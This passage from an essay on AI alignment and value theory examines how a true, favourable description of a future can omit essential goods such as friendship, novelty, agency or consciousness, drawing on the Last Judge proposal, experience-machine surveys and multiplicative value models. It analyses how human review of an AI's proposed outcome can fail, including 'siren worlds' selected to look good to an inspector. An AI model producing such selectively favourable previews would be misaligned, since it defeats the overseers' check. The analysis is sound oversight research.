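# Missing goods in descriptions of the future: how a favourable account can leave out what matters most

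## What it means for a description to leave out a loss

People choosing between possible futures have to rely on descriptions of them. A minister reads a forecast, and a family thinking of emigrating reads letters from a cousin. Any such description leaves out nearly everything about the future, and mostly this does no harm. It does harm when the future lacks something very important, the description doesn't mention this, and the rest of it is both true and pleasant. The reader may then approve a future they would have rejected if the description had included one more sentence.

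The problem comes up in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people want, because several proposals rely on someone judging a predicted future. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) sketched an AI that would act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He suggested that the builders might appoint a tolerant, broad-minded "Last Judge" in case they had got this wrong. The judge would peek at the outcome before they set the AI irrevocably in motion, and return one bit, 1 or 0. The judge could stop the project but not steer it, since steering would amount to taking over the world.

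Yudkowsky left open whether the safeguard would be necessary and what the judge would look at. The judge could hardly look at the whole outcome, because Yudkowsky had in mind a future of trillions of lives or many more, and spending one second on each of a trillion lives would take over 31,000 years. The judge would therefore look at a selection, which somebody or something would have to make.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, built the reviewer into the AI's goal. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is good instead of a list of good things. Christiano's procedure is a mathematical model of one human brain, which spends centuries reflecting on the good in an environment the designers specify. The AI's goal is whatever that brain settles on. The result is exactly defined, but nobody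 can work it out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog essay on the proposal, compares it to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The hope is that a powerful AI could approximate the result. Christiano did not think he had an adequate solution to the control problem. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, nobody before him had precisely specified a goal that would not lead to obviously terrible consequences.

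In a follow-up, *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano addresses the difficulty of evaluating something as large as a possible world. He writes U(w) for how good he would judge a possible world w to be after an idealised process of reflection, and the AI is to take the action a that maximises the expected value of U(w). But possible worlds are "complex and massive objects", and a person might have to become somebody very different to evaluate one. He therefore proposes a second function, U′(a), for how good he would judge the *action* to be, since actions are more familiar. As Christiano grants, though, one often wants to understand an action's consequences before judging it, and the consequences of switching on a powerful AI are a whole future. He was not much troubled by this, because the idealised reflection only has to be as wise as the AI it guides, but that reasoning does not apply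 to a less idealised reviewer.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses "genies", AIs that carry out a command and then wait for the next one. He notes that a genie might offer a preview, describing what it will do before it does it. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, part of a reading group on the book, asked how useful the preview would be. Her genie is well-meaning, has a fair grasp of its owner's values and tries hard to explain itself. It still has to summarise a great deal, because the future is big compared with a human brain or a short conversation. A genie that broadly understands its owner will have avoided the blatant disasters, so whatever would make the future worthless is probably subtle. The owner will notice a subtle fault only if the genie points it out, and the genie can do that only if it has registered the feature and suspects that the owner might hate it. If the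 genie is wrong about the owner's values and doesn't know where, its preview won't reveal the fault.

Nobody in Grace's story is hiding anything.

### Terms

A *description* is any finite account of a future that reaches someone who must judge that future, such as a summary, a story or a table of indicators. The *describer* is the person or AI system that writes it, such as Grace's genie. The *evaluator* is the person who approves, rejects or ranks futures based on it, such as the Last Judge.

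A *dimension of value*, a phrase that goes back to Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, is one respect in which a future can be better or worse for its own sake. Clean water doesn't count, because it makes a future better only through the health and comfort of the people who drink it. If the inhabitants of a future had no need of water, that future would be no worse for lacking it.

An *unmentioned loss* is a dimension on which the future does badly and which the description leaves out. The term also covers goods that nobody ever had, as in a society founded without them.

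Yudkowsky described how dimensions go missing, though he was writing about instructions, not descriptions. He represented human utility as a sum of components, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) and so on, one for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology, though he knew that human psychology does not really run on utility functions. If a programmer gives an AI ten commandments that convey the first ten components tolerably well, the AI will act in total disregard of U₁₁ through U₂₄₅. One of his illustrations is the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect human life and prevent pain and distress but disregard liberty.

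A report on the resulting world can have the same gap if its headings come from the same list as the AI's goals. With the ten commandments as headings, that world would rate as excellent under "safety" and "freedom from pain". It would also rate as excellent overall, because there would be no heading under which to record the loss of liberty.

### One settlement, four cases

Not every gap in a description is dangerous. According to one description of a settlement on another planet some centuries from now, its ten thousand inhabitants are healthy and safe, live to about a hundred and fifty, do light work, and are cheerful when a visitor speaks to them. This example concerns friendship, which the description does not mention.

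Suppose first that the settlers have no friends and the description states this loss, saying that each of them lives alone with machines that meet every need and that they form no attachments to one another. An evaluator may still approve the settlement, perhaps wrongly, but the mistake would lie in how they weighed a fact they knew. In most of Yudkowsky's own examples of what a Last Judge might face, the judge can likewise see the loss, however dreadful the decision is. He imagines the judge looking at weeping parents, whose infants an AI has diverted from growing up as human beings, and reading the moral philosophy that defends this. He also expects any good future to contain something that would horrify people now, as America in 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800.

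The settlers may also have plenty of friends that the describer never thought to mention. An evaluator could then take the silence for an absence and turn down a good future. Yudkowsky held that until the final launch one can always refuse, and humanity will be no worse off than before. He would have allowed the programmers about three tries at a satisfactory design. On that view, a mistaken refusal uses up one of the three tries, while a mistaken approval is permanent. But false alarms can also do harm. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a forum post critical of relying on the idea, describes a sensible team whose judge keeps pressing the off switch. The team fears that a rival will launch something worse, reasonably but wrongly concludes that the switch is faulty, and launches with it disabled.

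In another version of the case, friendship is again taken away and the description is unchanged, but the evaluator is a woman who has spent years visiting lonely old people. She first wants to know whom the settlers have dinner with, which is a question about the loss even though the description doesn't mention it. Whether any harm follows depends on whether she has somebody to ask, and on the answer.

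An engineer reads the same description, checks the food supply and the radiation shielding, finds both in order, and approves. If anyone had asked him whether it matters that people have friends, he would have said yes at once, but the question never came up. This is an unmentioned loss that the evaluator does not have in mind, and the usual word for his condition is *unawareness*, as opposed to uncertainty. Unlike the woman, who was uncertain whether the settlers had friends, the engineer had no opinion on the matter at all.

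The description is word for word the same for the settlement full of friends and the friendless one, so an evaluator cannot tell by reading it which settlement it describes. An evaluator can mistakenly approve a future because of this omission only if the good is missing and they do not know that it is. The woman and the engineer are therefore the people to worry about, and what helps one does little for the other.

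The woman needs a chance to ask questions, with enough time, a describer who answers honestly, and a rule for what to conclude if no answer comes. Yudkowsky specified what the Last Judge sends back but did not settle what the judge may ask while looking, which is the whole issue for her. The same chance would not help the engineer, because he would spend an hour of questions on the shielding. He needs someone or something else to bring up friendship, such as a list drawn up in advance, a second evaluator who has lived a different life, or a describer that mentions things he did not ask about.

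Grace's genie shows the limit of that last hope, because a describer can volunteer only what it has identified as a possible objection. The forum post on the Last Judge raises a worse possibility. Its judge is an idealised version of a real person, Steve, which some procedure extrapolates from him, and another such procedure sets the AI's goal. If both procedures rest on the same unexamined assumption, the judge may approve the very fault it was meant to catch. Steve will not object either, because if he had seen the fault he would not have joined the project. The post's scenarios are far-fetched in their details (in one, the judge knows that it is not really Steve and is too embarrassed to overrule human beings), but the underlying problem is ordinary, since a second reader who shares the first reader's blind spot provides little check.

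### Omission, lying and vagueness

A describer who lies has to write at least one false sentence, and a diligent enough evaluator can catch it by checking each sentence against the facts. The same check would not reveal an omission, because the settlers really are healthy and really do live to a hundred and fifty. So making an AI honest, in the sense that it asserts only what is true, would not by itself protect anyone from unmentioned losses.

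An omission also doesn't need a motive. Writers on alignment have imagined "siren worlds" and "marketing worlds", futures that rank highest in a search because they look good to an inspector, and in those cases heavy selection would produce the gaps. But a describer can also leave out friendship because the summary was getting long, or because its model of what the evaluator cares about didn't include friendship, and the evaluator reads the same words in every case.

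Omission also differs from vagueness. If a description says "the settlers flourish", an evaluator can ask what the describer means by flourishing. The sentence is false of the friendless settlement if flourishing includes friendship, but true if it covers only health and good cheer. An omission leaves the evaluator no such sentence to question. Replacing "about a hundred and fifty" with a median lifespan of 151.3 years, and doing the same for every other figure, would make the description much more precise but add nothing about friends. In practice the two overlap, since an evaluator who reads "flourish" may imagine that the settlers have friends and believe the describer said so.

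### The argument

The worry can now take the form of an argument with four premises.

1. A true and favourable description can be silent about an essential good.
2. The absence of one such good can remove most of a future's value.
3. Evaluators tend not to notice the silence.
4. The process that produced the future will not reliably supply the good unasked.

Therefore an evaluator may approve a future that is nearly worthless by the evaluator's own standards.

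The words "own standards" are important here, as an example from Yudkowsky shows. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A respects his decision but does not give him what he wanted. The engineer's approval is like Fred's request for box A. We can call it a mistake without a theory of objective value and without overruling him about what matters, because he already thinks that friendship matters and one sentence about the settlers' evenings would change his verdict. Yudkowsky would put this at a "short distance" from the engineer's present self, meaning that he would readily agree if someone explained it. There may also be losses that a person could appreciate only after years of education. Those raise the question of whose standards ought to count, but the argument does not depend on them.

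The argument depends on all four premises. If the first is false, the loss would appear somewhere in the text. If the second is false, the evaluator approves a future that is somewhat worse than it seemed, which happens often and is seldom a catastrophe. If the third is false, the evaluator would look for the loss. If the fourth is false, the omission does no harm, because the settlers will have friends whether or not anybody asked. The third and fourth premises are also claims about what tends to happen, so the argument can establish only a risk, and the size of that risk depends on how strong the two tendencies are.

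## Novelty, agency and conscious experience: three goods that can vanish unnoticed

The argument's first premise is that a true and favourable description can omit an essential good. The friendless settlement may make such an omission look easier than it is, because its description was only one sentence long. A fairer test would use a fuller description, written by careful people to sound attractive, and goods that hardly anyone would call optional.

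### The removal test

The removal test checks whether a description of the future rules out the loss of a particular good. The evaluator imagines a future that has the good and in which every sentence of the description is true, then removes the good, changing as little else as possible, and rereads the description. If a sentence has become false, the description rules out the loss. If every sentence is still true, the evaluator cannot tell from the description which of the two futures is on offer. Sometimes a sentence is true on one reading of a word and false on another. The description then rules out the loss only if the describer meant the word in the second sense.

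A description of the future leaves open whether a good will exist if its sentences could all be true whether or not the future contained that good. Adding sentences rules out some futures, but it guarantees the good only if at least one of the added sentences would be false without it.

The first premise is only that a loss is possible, and the test can show that. It doesn't show how likely the loss is or identify the goods that might be lost. Someone has to think of friendship before they can remove it, so the engineer who overlooked it when approving the friendless settlement could not have run the test on it.

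G. E. Moore used a related method in *Principia Ethica* (1903). To find out which things are good in themselves, he asked what value each would have if it existed quite alone. He imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one extremely beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and judged it better that the beautiful one should exist. The removal test instead takes one thing out and keeps everything else. The difference matters because, as Moore insisted, a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. Novelty alone is worth next to nothing (a universe containing only an endless string of random digits would have plenty of it), yet a life without any might be a poor one. The removal test also concerns whether sentences are true, while Moore's question was about worth, so each good needs a further argument that its absence is a loss.

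For the description, a good candidate comes from Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay which argues that few of the futures open to humanity come near the best one. They sketch a "Common-sense utopia", which a person of easygoing liberal views might consider at least half as good as the best future humanity could feasibly reach. Its seven sentences amount to this:

- A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere as they choose, and all of them are "wonderfully happy".
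- They are free to do almost anything they want that harms nobody, and they are spared unnecessary suffering.
- They can choose among diverse groups and cultures.
- Science and technology move ahead without endangering the world.
- Collaboration and bargaining have taken the place of war.
- The environment has recovered, and Earth is a natural paradise.
- Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

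Moorhouse and MacAskill do not think this is enough. They wrote the sketch to introduce a list of what could still be wrong with such a future, so its gaps are not oversights. Still, it covers happiness, freedom, knowledge, peace and nature, and many people would accept it immediately.

### Novelty

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has every human value except boredom. It replays a single, highly optimised experience forever.

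Novelty in this sense allows some repetition. Yudkowsky pointed out elsewhere that nobody should want to get bored with breathing or thinking, and that changing the colour of the pixels doesn't make a video game level new. On his account, what should vary lies somewhere between the two, and a rough sign of it is that there is still something to learn. Removing novelty therefore means removing learning and change from people's days, though they would still breathe and think.

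Suppose that nearly all of the hundred billion people relive one perfect afternoon for ever, each time with no memory of the last. They are very happy, and they are free to do almost anything they want, but they want only the afternoon. Other groups and cultures exist and would take them in. Nobody fights, the forests have grown back, and the animals are well. In the sketch, scientific understanding must also advance, which requires new discoveries, but a few thousand researchers or machines could make them while everyone else relives the afternoon. The sketch therefore guarantees that there is some novelty in the world, but not that most people have any in their lives.

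The word "diverse" may make this harder to see. One of the possible catastrophes on Moorhouse and MacAskill's list is a future of almost identical lives, each tuned to be as good as possible on its own. The Common-sense utopia rules that out, because people living identical lives could hardly form a diverse range of cultures. But people can differ from one another at any one time even if no one's own life ever changes.

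An argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams suggests that people would notice the loss of novelty. Mitchell-Yellin (2021) explains in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* that Williams took his example from an opera about Elena Makropulos, who has lived for three hundred years at a biological age of 42. Everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her, and she is so bored that she no longer desires anything. Williams distinguished desires that people have on the assumption that they will be alive, such as the desire for a fine meal, from "categorical" desires, such as the desire to finish a book, which give them a reason to go on living. He argued that over a long enough life, a person's categorical desires must either stop motivating them or change so much that the later person is somebody else.

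Critics have replied that personalities change a lot even within an ordinary lifetime, yet nobody concludes that the old man and the boy he once was are two people. Some categorical desires may also be inexhaustible, either because their objects can never be fully attained or because they are worth satisfying again and again. Whether someone would get bored may just depend on their psychology. Mitchell-Yellin thinks participants in the debate focus too much on desires and too little on values. In his view, the worst threat to a meaningful endless life is that the things a person finds worthwhile may stop being available.

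Elena Makropulos, though, is miserable, so it would be wrong to describe her as wonderfully happy. As long as people can be bored, their mood gives an evaluator indirect evidence of whether their lives contain novelty. The perfect afternoon breaks this connection by wiping people's memories, and removing their boredom would break it more thoroughly. *Utopic Nightmares*, a forum post, suggests that people might edit boredom out of themselves, or take direct control of when they feel it, once technical advances no longer make up for a life of less than perfect pleasure. The post calls this an alarming proposition. After the edit, "wonderfully happy" would be true of people whose lives never changed, even if they kept their memories.

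One reply is that people edited in this way have lost nothing, since they miss nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* treats safe, permanent bliss as the worst case in a society with full control over its material conditions, and reports that Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss it reflexively. A possible objection is that boredom is a sign that a person has stopped learning or making progress, and suppressing it does not fix that. But this objection works only if learning matters apart from how it feels, which is what the two sides disagree about.

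People's dread of repetition does not settle the matter either, because they are poor judges of how repetition feels. O'Brien (2019), in seven studies with 3,356 participants, found that many repeated experiences are more enjoyable than people expect. The explanation somewhat supports Yudkowsky, however, because people who went back to something complicated, such as a big museum, found things they had missed the first time. Literal repetition was not especially fun, and an exact replay would offer nothing new to find.

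Theories of wellbeing try to explain what makes a life good for the person living it. The three main ones, as listed by Moorhouse and MacAskill, disagree about this case. According to *hedonism*, only how good or bad conscious experiences feel matters, so a person who enjoys the same afternoon for ever loses nothing. According to *preference-satisfactionism*, wellbeing is getting what you want, so people who no longer want novelty are no worse off without it. *Objective list* theories add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, which benefit people whether or not they want them. On most such lists, someone who will never learn anything again has lost something.

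The argument can survive this disagreement because its conclusion is about the evaluator's own standards. Approving the perfect afternoon is a mistake for an evaluator who wants people to go on learning, whatever the inhabitants have been trained to want, but not for a consistent hedonist. It also helps to ask, as Williams did, whether a future life offers hope for the desires a person has *now*. A woman who wants to finish her book is not comforted to hear that she will have stopped caring about it by then.

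### Agency and contact with reality

*Value is Fragile* describes a mind that has the feelings people most enjoy but lacks the idea that they should be about anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky says the mind has become its own "experience machine".

The phrase comes from *The Experience Machine*, a thought experiment in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick described a machine that could give you any experience you wanted by stimulating your brain. You might seem to be finishing a masterpiece or making a friend while you were actually floating in a tank with electrodes on your head. He asked whether you should plug in for life. In a later version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, friendly beings from another galaxy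 provide the machines, everyone else can have one too, and you forget that you ever plugged in.

Suppose everybody in the Common-sense utopia enters a tank of their own free will. They may leave whenever they want, but they never do, because they have forgotten the tank. The utopia's favourable description still fits. They are living on Earth, they are wonderfully happy, and they have done what they wanted and harmed nobody. They could have joined any of the groups and cultures outside, and some robots keep the science going. War is over, and Earth is more untrammelled because nobody walks about on it. An evaluator could perhaps object to the word "happy". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ordinary people's idea of happiness is partly an evaluation of a life, so some of them might refuse to call a deceived person happy. It also retells Shelly Kagan's example of a businessman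 who believes that his family and colleagues love him, when they are all deceiving him for gain. Whether or not we call him happy, his own account of his day would match that of a man whose family does love him.

Nozick expected nearly everyone to refuse the experience machine, which would suggest that most people consider missing contact with reality a loss by their own standards. Dozens of philosophers have treated this refusal as a decisive refutation of hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which so many people care about reality because it is valuable. Since 2010, researchers have run experiments to look for a better explanation.

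The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave it. In one version, their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and in another, they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. People who value reality for itself should want to leave, at least for Monaco. If they don't, the explanation may be *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are.

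Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, saw that this reversal only moves the status quo into the machine. He first gave Nozick's scenario to first-year marketing and philosophy students, then wrote one about a stranger, Boris, who has been switched between reality and a machine without knowing it, spending half his life in each. Boris must now choose one permanently, and the machine is far more enjoyable. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that a person could value reality and still think that Boris should give it up for that much pleasure, and so used a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, reported surveys in which people chose for themselves, with or without being told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines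 of their own.

| Experiment | The choice | Respondents | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | Nozick's scenario | 79 students | 84% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Already in the machine; reality is prison | 24 students | 13% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Already in the machine; reality is wealth in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Weijers (2013) | Boris; the machine is far more enjoyable | 77 students | 45% |
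| Rowland | Boris; equally happy either way | 81 people online | 90% |
| Weijers (2019) | For oneself; the machine is far more enjoyable | 140 people online | 58% |
| Weijers (2019) | The same, with family and friends in machines | 101 people online | 32% |

The 13 per cent is the most quoted of these figures and the least informative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as De Brigard's result without mentioning the prison, and someone who cares about reality may well still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The Monaco version is a better test, but it had only 24 students, so the true share could easily be anywhere from a third to two thirds. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the machine.

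Status quo bias seems to explain only part of the preference for reality. In a talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers broke down the steps by which he reduced the share of people choosing reality from 84 per cent to 45. Cutting distracting features from Nozick's scenario accounted for 16 percentage points, having people choose for a stranger for 12, and giving the stranger a past split evenly between the machine and reality for another 12. Even if both changes involving the stranger worked by reducing status quo bias, 16 of the 40 points have some other source. Some of that came from people not accepting the terms of the scenario. About a third of the students who chose reality in Nozick's version gave reasons that broke its rules, for instance that the machine might fail. Philosophers do no better at this. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* describes a study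 by Guido Löhr of whether experts are immune to such biases, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the case in some way, against 39 per cent of laypeople.

Rowland's finding that 90 per cent chose reality is the best evidence that people count losing it as a loss. Seven of the eight dissenters had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the form had no box for "equally good". Rowland answers that only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that it made no difference, and that indifferent people should have divided about evenly between the two boxes. This seems fair, though it relies on people volunteering their indifference. A harder problem is that Boris gives up nothing for reality in this version. Anyone with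 the slightest doubt about hedonism should therefore choose it just in case, so the result shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

For many people, "reality" may largely mean other people. The share who stayed out fell from 58 per cent to 32 when family and friends had gone into machines, although the world outside was just as real. The philosopher Basil Smith argued in 2011 that De Brigard's students were reluctant to lose particular people and places, which is attachment rather than bias. An experiment by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven suggests that perception of the world matters too. Only 29 per cent of their respondents accepted a machine, but 53 per cent accepted a pill that improved their feelings and left their perception of the world intact. A pill is more familiar than a tank, so concern for reality may not explain the whole gap.

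Agency, the power to form aims, act on them and make a difference by doing so, is a different good from contact with reality, and a person could lack it in the real world. A small change in the wording of Weijers's surveys comes close to testing whether people value it separately. In 2011 his text stated that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) wanted Boris to plug in. In 2012 it stated that people only *felt* as if they made such decisions, and 55 per cent wanted him to plug in. With samples of that size, the difference could be chance, so the surveys give little reason to think that the students cared much about real autonomy as long as people in the machine felt autonomous.

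Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example without a tank, a future filled with "happiness machines", beings who live in bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. Suppose the hundred billion people are like that. They are free to do almost anything they want if freedom means that nobody stands in their way, because they want only to carry on as they are, but they aren't free if it means being able to form and pursue aims of their own. "Choose" is ambiguous too. Some philosophers hold that you can do something if you would do it if you wanted to, and in that sense a happiness machine can join any culture it likes. An evaluator who takes "free" to mean the absence of jailers and censors still doesn't know who designed the inhabitants' wishes. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that people may one day be able to engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so as to be highly satisfied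 with mediocre circumstances.

A hedonist denies that contact with reality or agency matters in itself, because two lives that feel the same are equally good for the people who live them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that every theory on which only mental states count must agree, including the theory that wellbeing consists in *believing* that you get what you want. The usual preference theory requires that you actually get what you want, so someone who wants to write a novel loses out in the tank. It also implies that the minority who want to plug in are better off there, and that a happiness machine that wants only bliss gets all it wants. Objective list theorists can count the loss of contact with reality and the loss of agency directly, since a simulated friend is not a friend and a being that never acts achieves nothing.

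The disagreement can also produce the opposite error. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that if conscious experience is all that matters, a future rich in striving and achievement may waste resources that could have gone to happiness machines. A hedonist should therefore also worry about what the Common-sense utopia leaves out, because it describes the inhabitants as "wonderfully happy" without specifying how much happier they could have been.

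### Conscious experience

The last mind described in *Value is Fragile* has all of human value except the valuing of subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to savour them. Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible, because consciousness still confuses him to some extent. He adds that a universe without anyone to witness it might as well not exist. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a whole society like this, which he called a Disneyland without children. It has economic and technological marvels, and structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but no one whose welfare matters.

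Yudkowsky's doubt matters for the removal test, which needs a future where the good is gone and the rest is still in place. Some philosophers of mind hold that anything that functions in every respect like a delighted scientist is delighted. If they are right, nobody can remove the delight without changing the functioning. But Disneyland without children does not require such a perfect copy, because the systems that run its economy need not resemble people on the inside, or even in conversation. It requires only that some possible systems can do research, trade and engineering and feel nothing, which is a much weaker assumption, though still an unproven one.

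The Common-sense utopia rules out the loss of conscious experience only if the describer means by "people" and "wonderfully happy" what the evaluator means. Beings that feel nothing are not wonderfully happy, and most readers would not call them people either. But a describer who counts as a person anything that behaves like one, and who measures happiness with a questionnaire, might in good faith write the same description of a population that feels nothing. The description would then be false, so this would strictly be an error rather than an omission. The evaluator would find it just as hard to catch, because nothing in the wording suggests asking whether the population feels anything.

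Part of the difficulty is that ordinary words about activities lead readers to assume that someone is there to experience them. Linguists say that a sentence *presupposes* something if both the sentence and its denial take it for granted. "The colonists enjoyed the concert" and "the colonists did not enjoy the concert" both leave the reader picturing an audience. An evaluator can therefore ask whether the colonists enjoyed the concert and receive an honest answer without ever asking whether anyone was there to hear it. "People" has a similar effect. "Discover" can be used accurately even where nobody feels anything. Engineers say that a program discovered a fault, and Yudkowsky credits his nonsentient agent with genuine discoveries. But most of the discoverers readers know about were human beings with hopes and disappointments, so readers tend to imagine someone similar.

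Shortening the Common-sense utopia can produce a description that is entirely true but leaves out consciousness. Suppose the opening sentences, on happiness, freedom and choice of culture, are removed. In the four that remain, science and technology advance without endangering the world, collaboration and bargaining have replaced war, Earth has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. All of this could be true of Disneyland without children. The non-biological beings there do not suffer at all, because they can't, and an evaluator who cared mainly about suffering might find no future more reassuring. This kind of omission is not unusual, since a table of indicators for output, patents, forest cover and years without war also leaves out consciousness.

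Theories of wellbeing divide differently over the loss of conscious experience. Hedonists, who had no need to object to the endless afternoon or the tank, hold that a world without experience contains no wellbeing. Objective list theorists have to decide whether knowledge and achievement have any value in a being that feels nothing. Moore saw some value in a beautiful world nobody would ever see, but he thought that the most valuable things by far were states of consciousness, such as the pleasures of company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. Preference theory gives the oddest result. If wanting something is just being disposed to bring it about, the nonsentient discoverer gets what it wants and has lost nothing. A preference theorist can avoid this by counting only the wants of conscious beings, but an evaluator who adopts that rule then needs to know whether the beings in the description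 are conscious.

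## Can one missing good cost most of a future's value?

The argument's second premise is that one missing good can remove most of a future's value. The Common-sense utopia could lack novelty or agency, but if each made up only a small share of the future's value, an evaluator who approved this utopia would have little to regret. Whether one missing good can remove most of the value depends on how goods combine.

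### Three ways of combining scores

Suppose a future has five dimensions of value, and someone scores each from 0 (none of that good) to 1 (as much as anyone could hope for). Three simple formulas can combine the five scores into one.

- The *average* gives each good its own share, whatever the others are like. Plenty of one makes up for a lack of another.
- The *product*, which is the multiplicative view, comes from multiplying the five scores together. How much one good adds depends on the rest, and a single 0 brings the total to 0.
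- The *minimum* is just the lowest score. Improving any of the other four changes nothing.

Suppose a description gives four goods a score of 0.95 each and omits the fifth. An evaluator who knows nothing about the fifth good might treat every score from 0 to 1 as equally likely for it.

| Fifth score | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, like the others | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 (expected value) | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
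| 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |

The four reported scores multiply to 0.81 and the fifth averages 0.5, so the expected product is 0.41. The expected minimum is just under 0.5 because the minimum cannot exceed 0.95.

If the future's value is the average of the five scores, an evaluator can tolerate not knowing the fifth, because the value must lie between 0.76 and 0.96. If it is the product, the value could be anything from 0 to 0.81, so the four good scores set only an upper limit. If it is the minimum, improving the four reported scores makes almost no difference, since raising them all to 1 would increase the expected value by little more than 0.001.

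Even if a future's value is the average of its dimensions, a description is a reliable guide to that value only when it covers most of what matters. If there were ten dimensions and the description still reported only four, the value could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.98. The result also depends on the weights. A hedonist in effect gives pleasure all the weight, so for a hedonist a future without pleasure has no value, even though the dimensions are averaged rather than multiplied.

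### Value as a gamble

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future's value, such as 0.41, on a scale where extinction is 0 and a "best feasible future" is 1. The best feasible future need not be perfect. It is what humanity would achieve at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They value any other future by comparing it with a gamble between these two. A future is worth 0.3, for example, if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. They call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly-great" and one worth more than 0.9 "near-best", or a "eutopia".

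Large losses are harder to believe in when measured this way. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the essay, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's username) offer a choice between the Common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a truly best-case future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction in a few hundred years. They intuitively strongly favour the utopia, which puts its value above 0.1, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken.

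The intuition may also come from an aversion to extinction, or to risking so much on a single gamble, and the measure cannot separate either feeling from a judgment of how good the utopia is. The zero point is also imprecise. OscarD, a reader of the summary, objected that humanity could die out violently or at the end of a long and pleasant decline, and MacAskill conceded that an exact zero would require a very specific outcome.

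The second premise needs a slightly different gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future against the best one humanity could reach, but the premise is about how much a single good contributes to a particular future, so the prize should be that same future with the good restored. An evaluator would choose between keeping the friendless settlement and tossing a coin, with one side giving the same settlement with friendship and the other meaning that no settlement is ever founded. Someone who keeps the friendless settlement thinks that friendship accounts for less than half of the value of the settlement with friendship, which seems reasonable when the friendless one has ten thousand healthy, cheerful people.

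The result is different for Bostrom's Disneyland without children. An evaluator who cares only about welfare, and agrees that nobody there has any, would give up that future for even a 1 per cent chance of the same civilisation with people in it, because they would lose nothing if the gamble failed. So the premise can be true of one good and false of another for the same person.

People in the experience-machine surveys chose between two certain lives, so their answers do not show how much of a life's value they think contact with reality accounts for. A coin toss of this kind could show whether people think it accounts for more than half.

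### The toy model

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that on many moral views, the value of the future is roughly a product of fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity, as could a future of happy and widely diverse engineered drones, because they lack autonomy.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of N factors. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each averages 0.5, so the expected value of the future is 2^−N, which halves with every factor added. With five factors, it is around 0.03. A future at the 75th centile, better than three quarters of the possibilities, is worth 0.034. One at the 99.9th centile, which they treat here as the best feasible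 future, is worth about 0.48.

Most futures in the model do badly because several factors are mediocre, so these figures are weak evidence that one missing good ruins a future. Five factors of 0.5 multiply to 0.03 with nothing missing. A footnote to the essay gives a more relevant example, with six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78 and their product is 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be about 0.71, so one bad factor accounts for nearly all of the fall.

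The model assumes that goods multiply, so it cannot be used to show that they do. The argument for the assumption relies on analogies. One is with wealth, where people who do well on every contributing factor end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most of them. But wealth is a means to other things, and the factors that produce it (living in a rich country, good health, luck) may multiply even if the things that matter for their own sake do not.

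The other analogy is closer. Someone whose life is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression may have a level of wellbeing nearer to the median life's than to that of the best lives. This is plausible, and it shows that one problem can remove much of a life's value. But the median life is well worth living, so the example gives no reason to expect the value to fall to zero. Pain and depression are also bads that have been added to a life, while the premise is about missing goods.

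The random draws are also a simplification, because people may deliberately aim at good outcomes. *Convergence and Compromise* is an essay from Forethought, the research organisation that published *No Easy Eutopia*. It points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet powered flight is common because people worked towards it. Even if few possible futures are good, it does not follow that the future's expected value is close to zero.

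#### How many factors?

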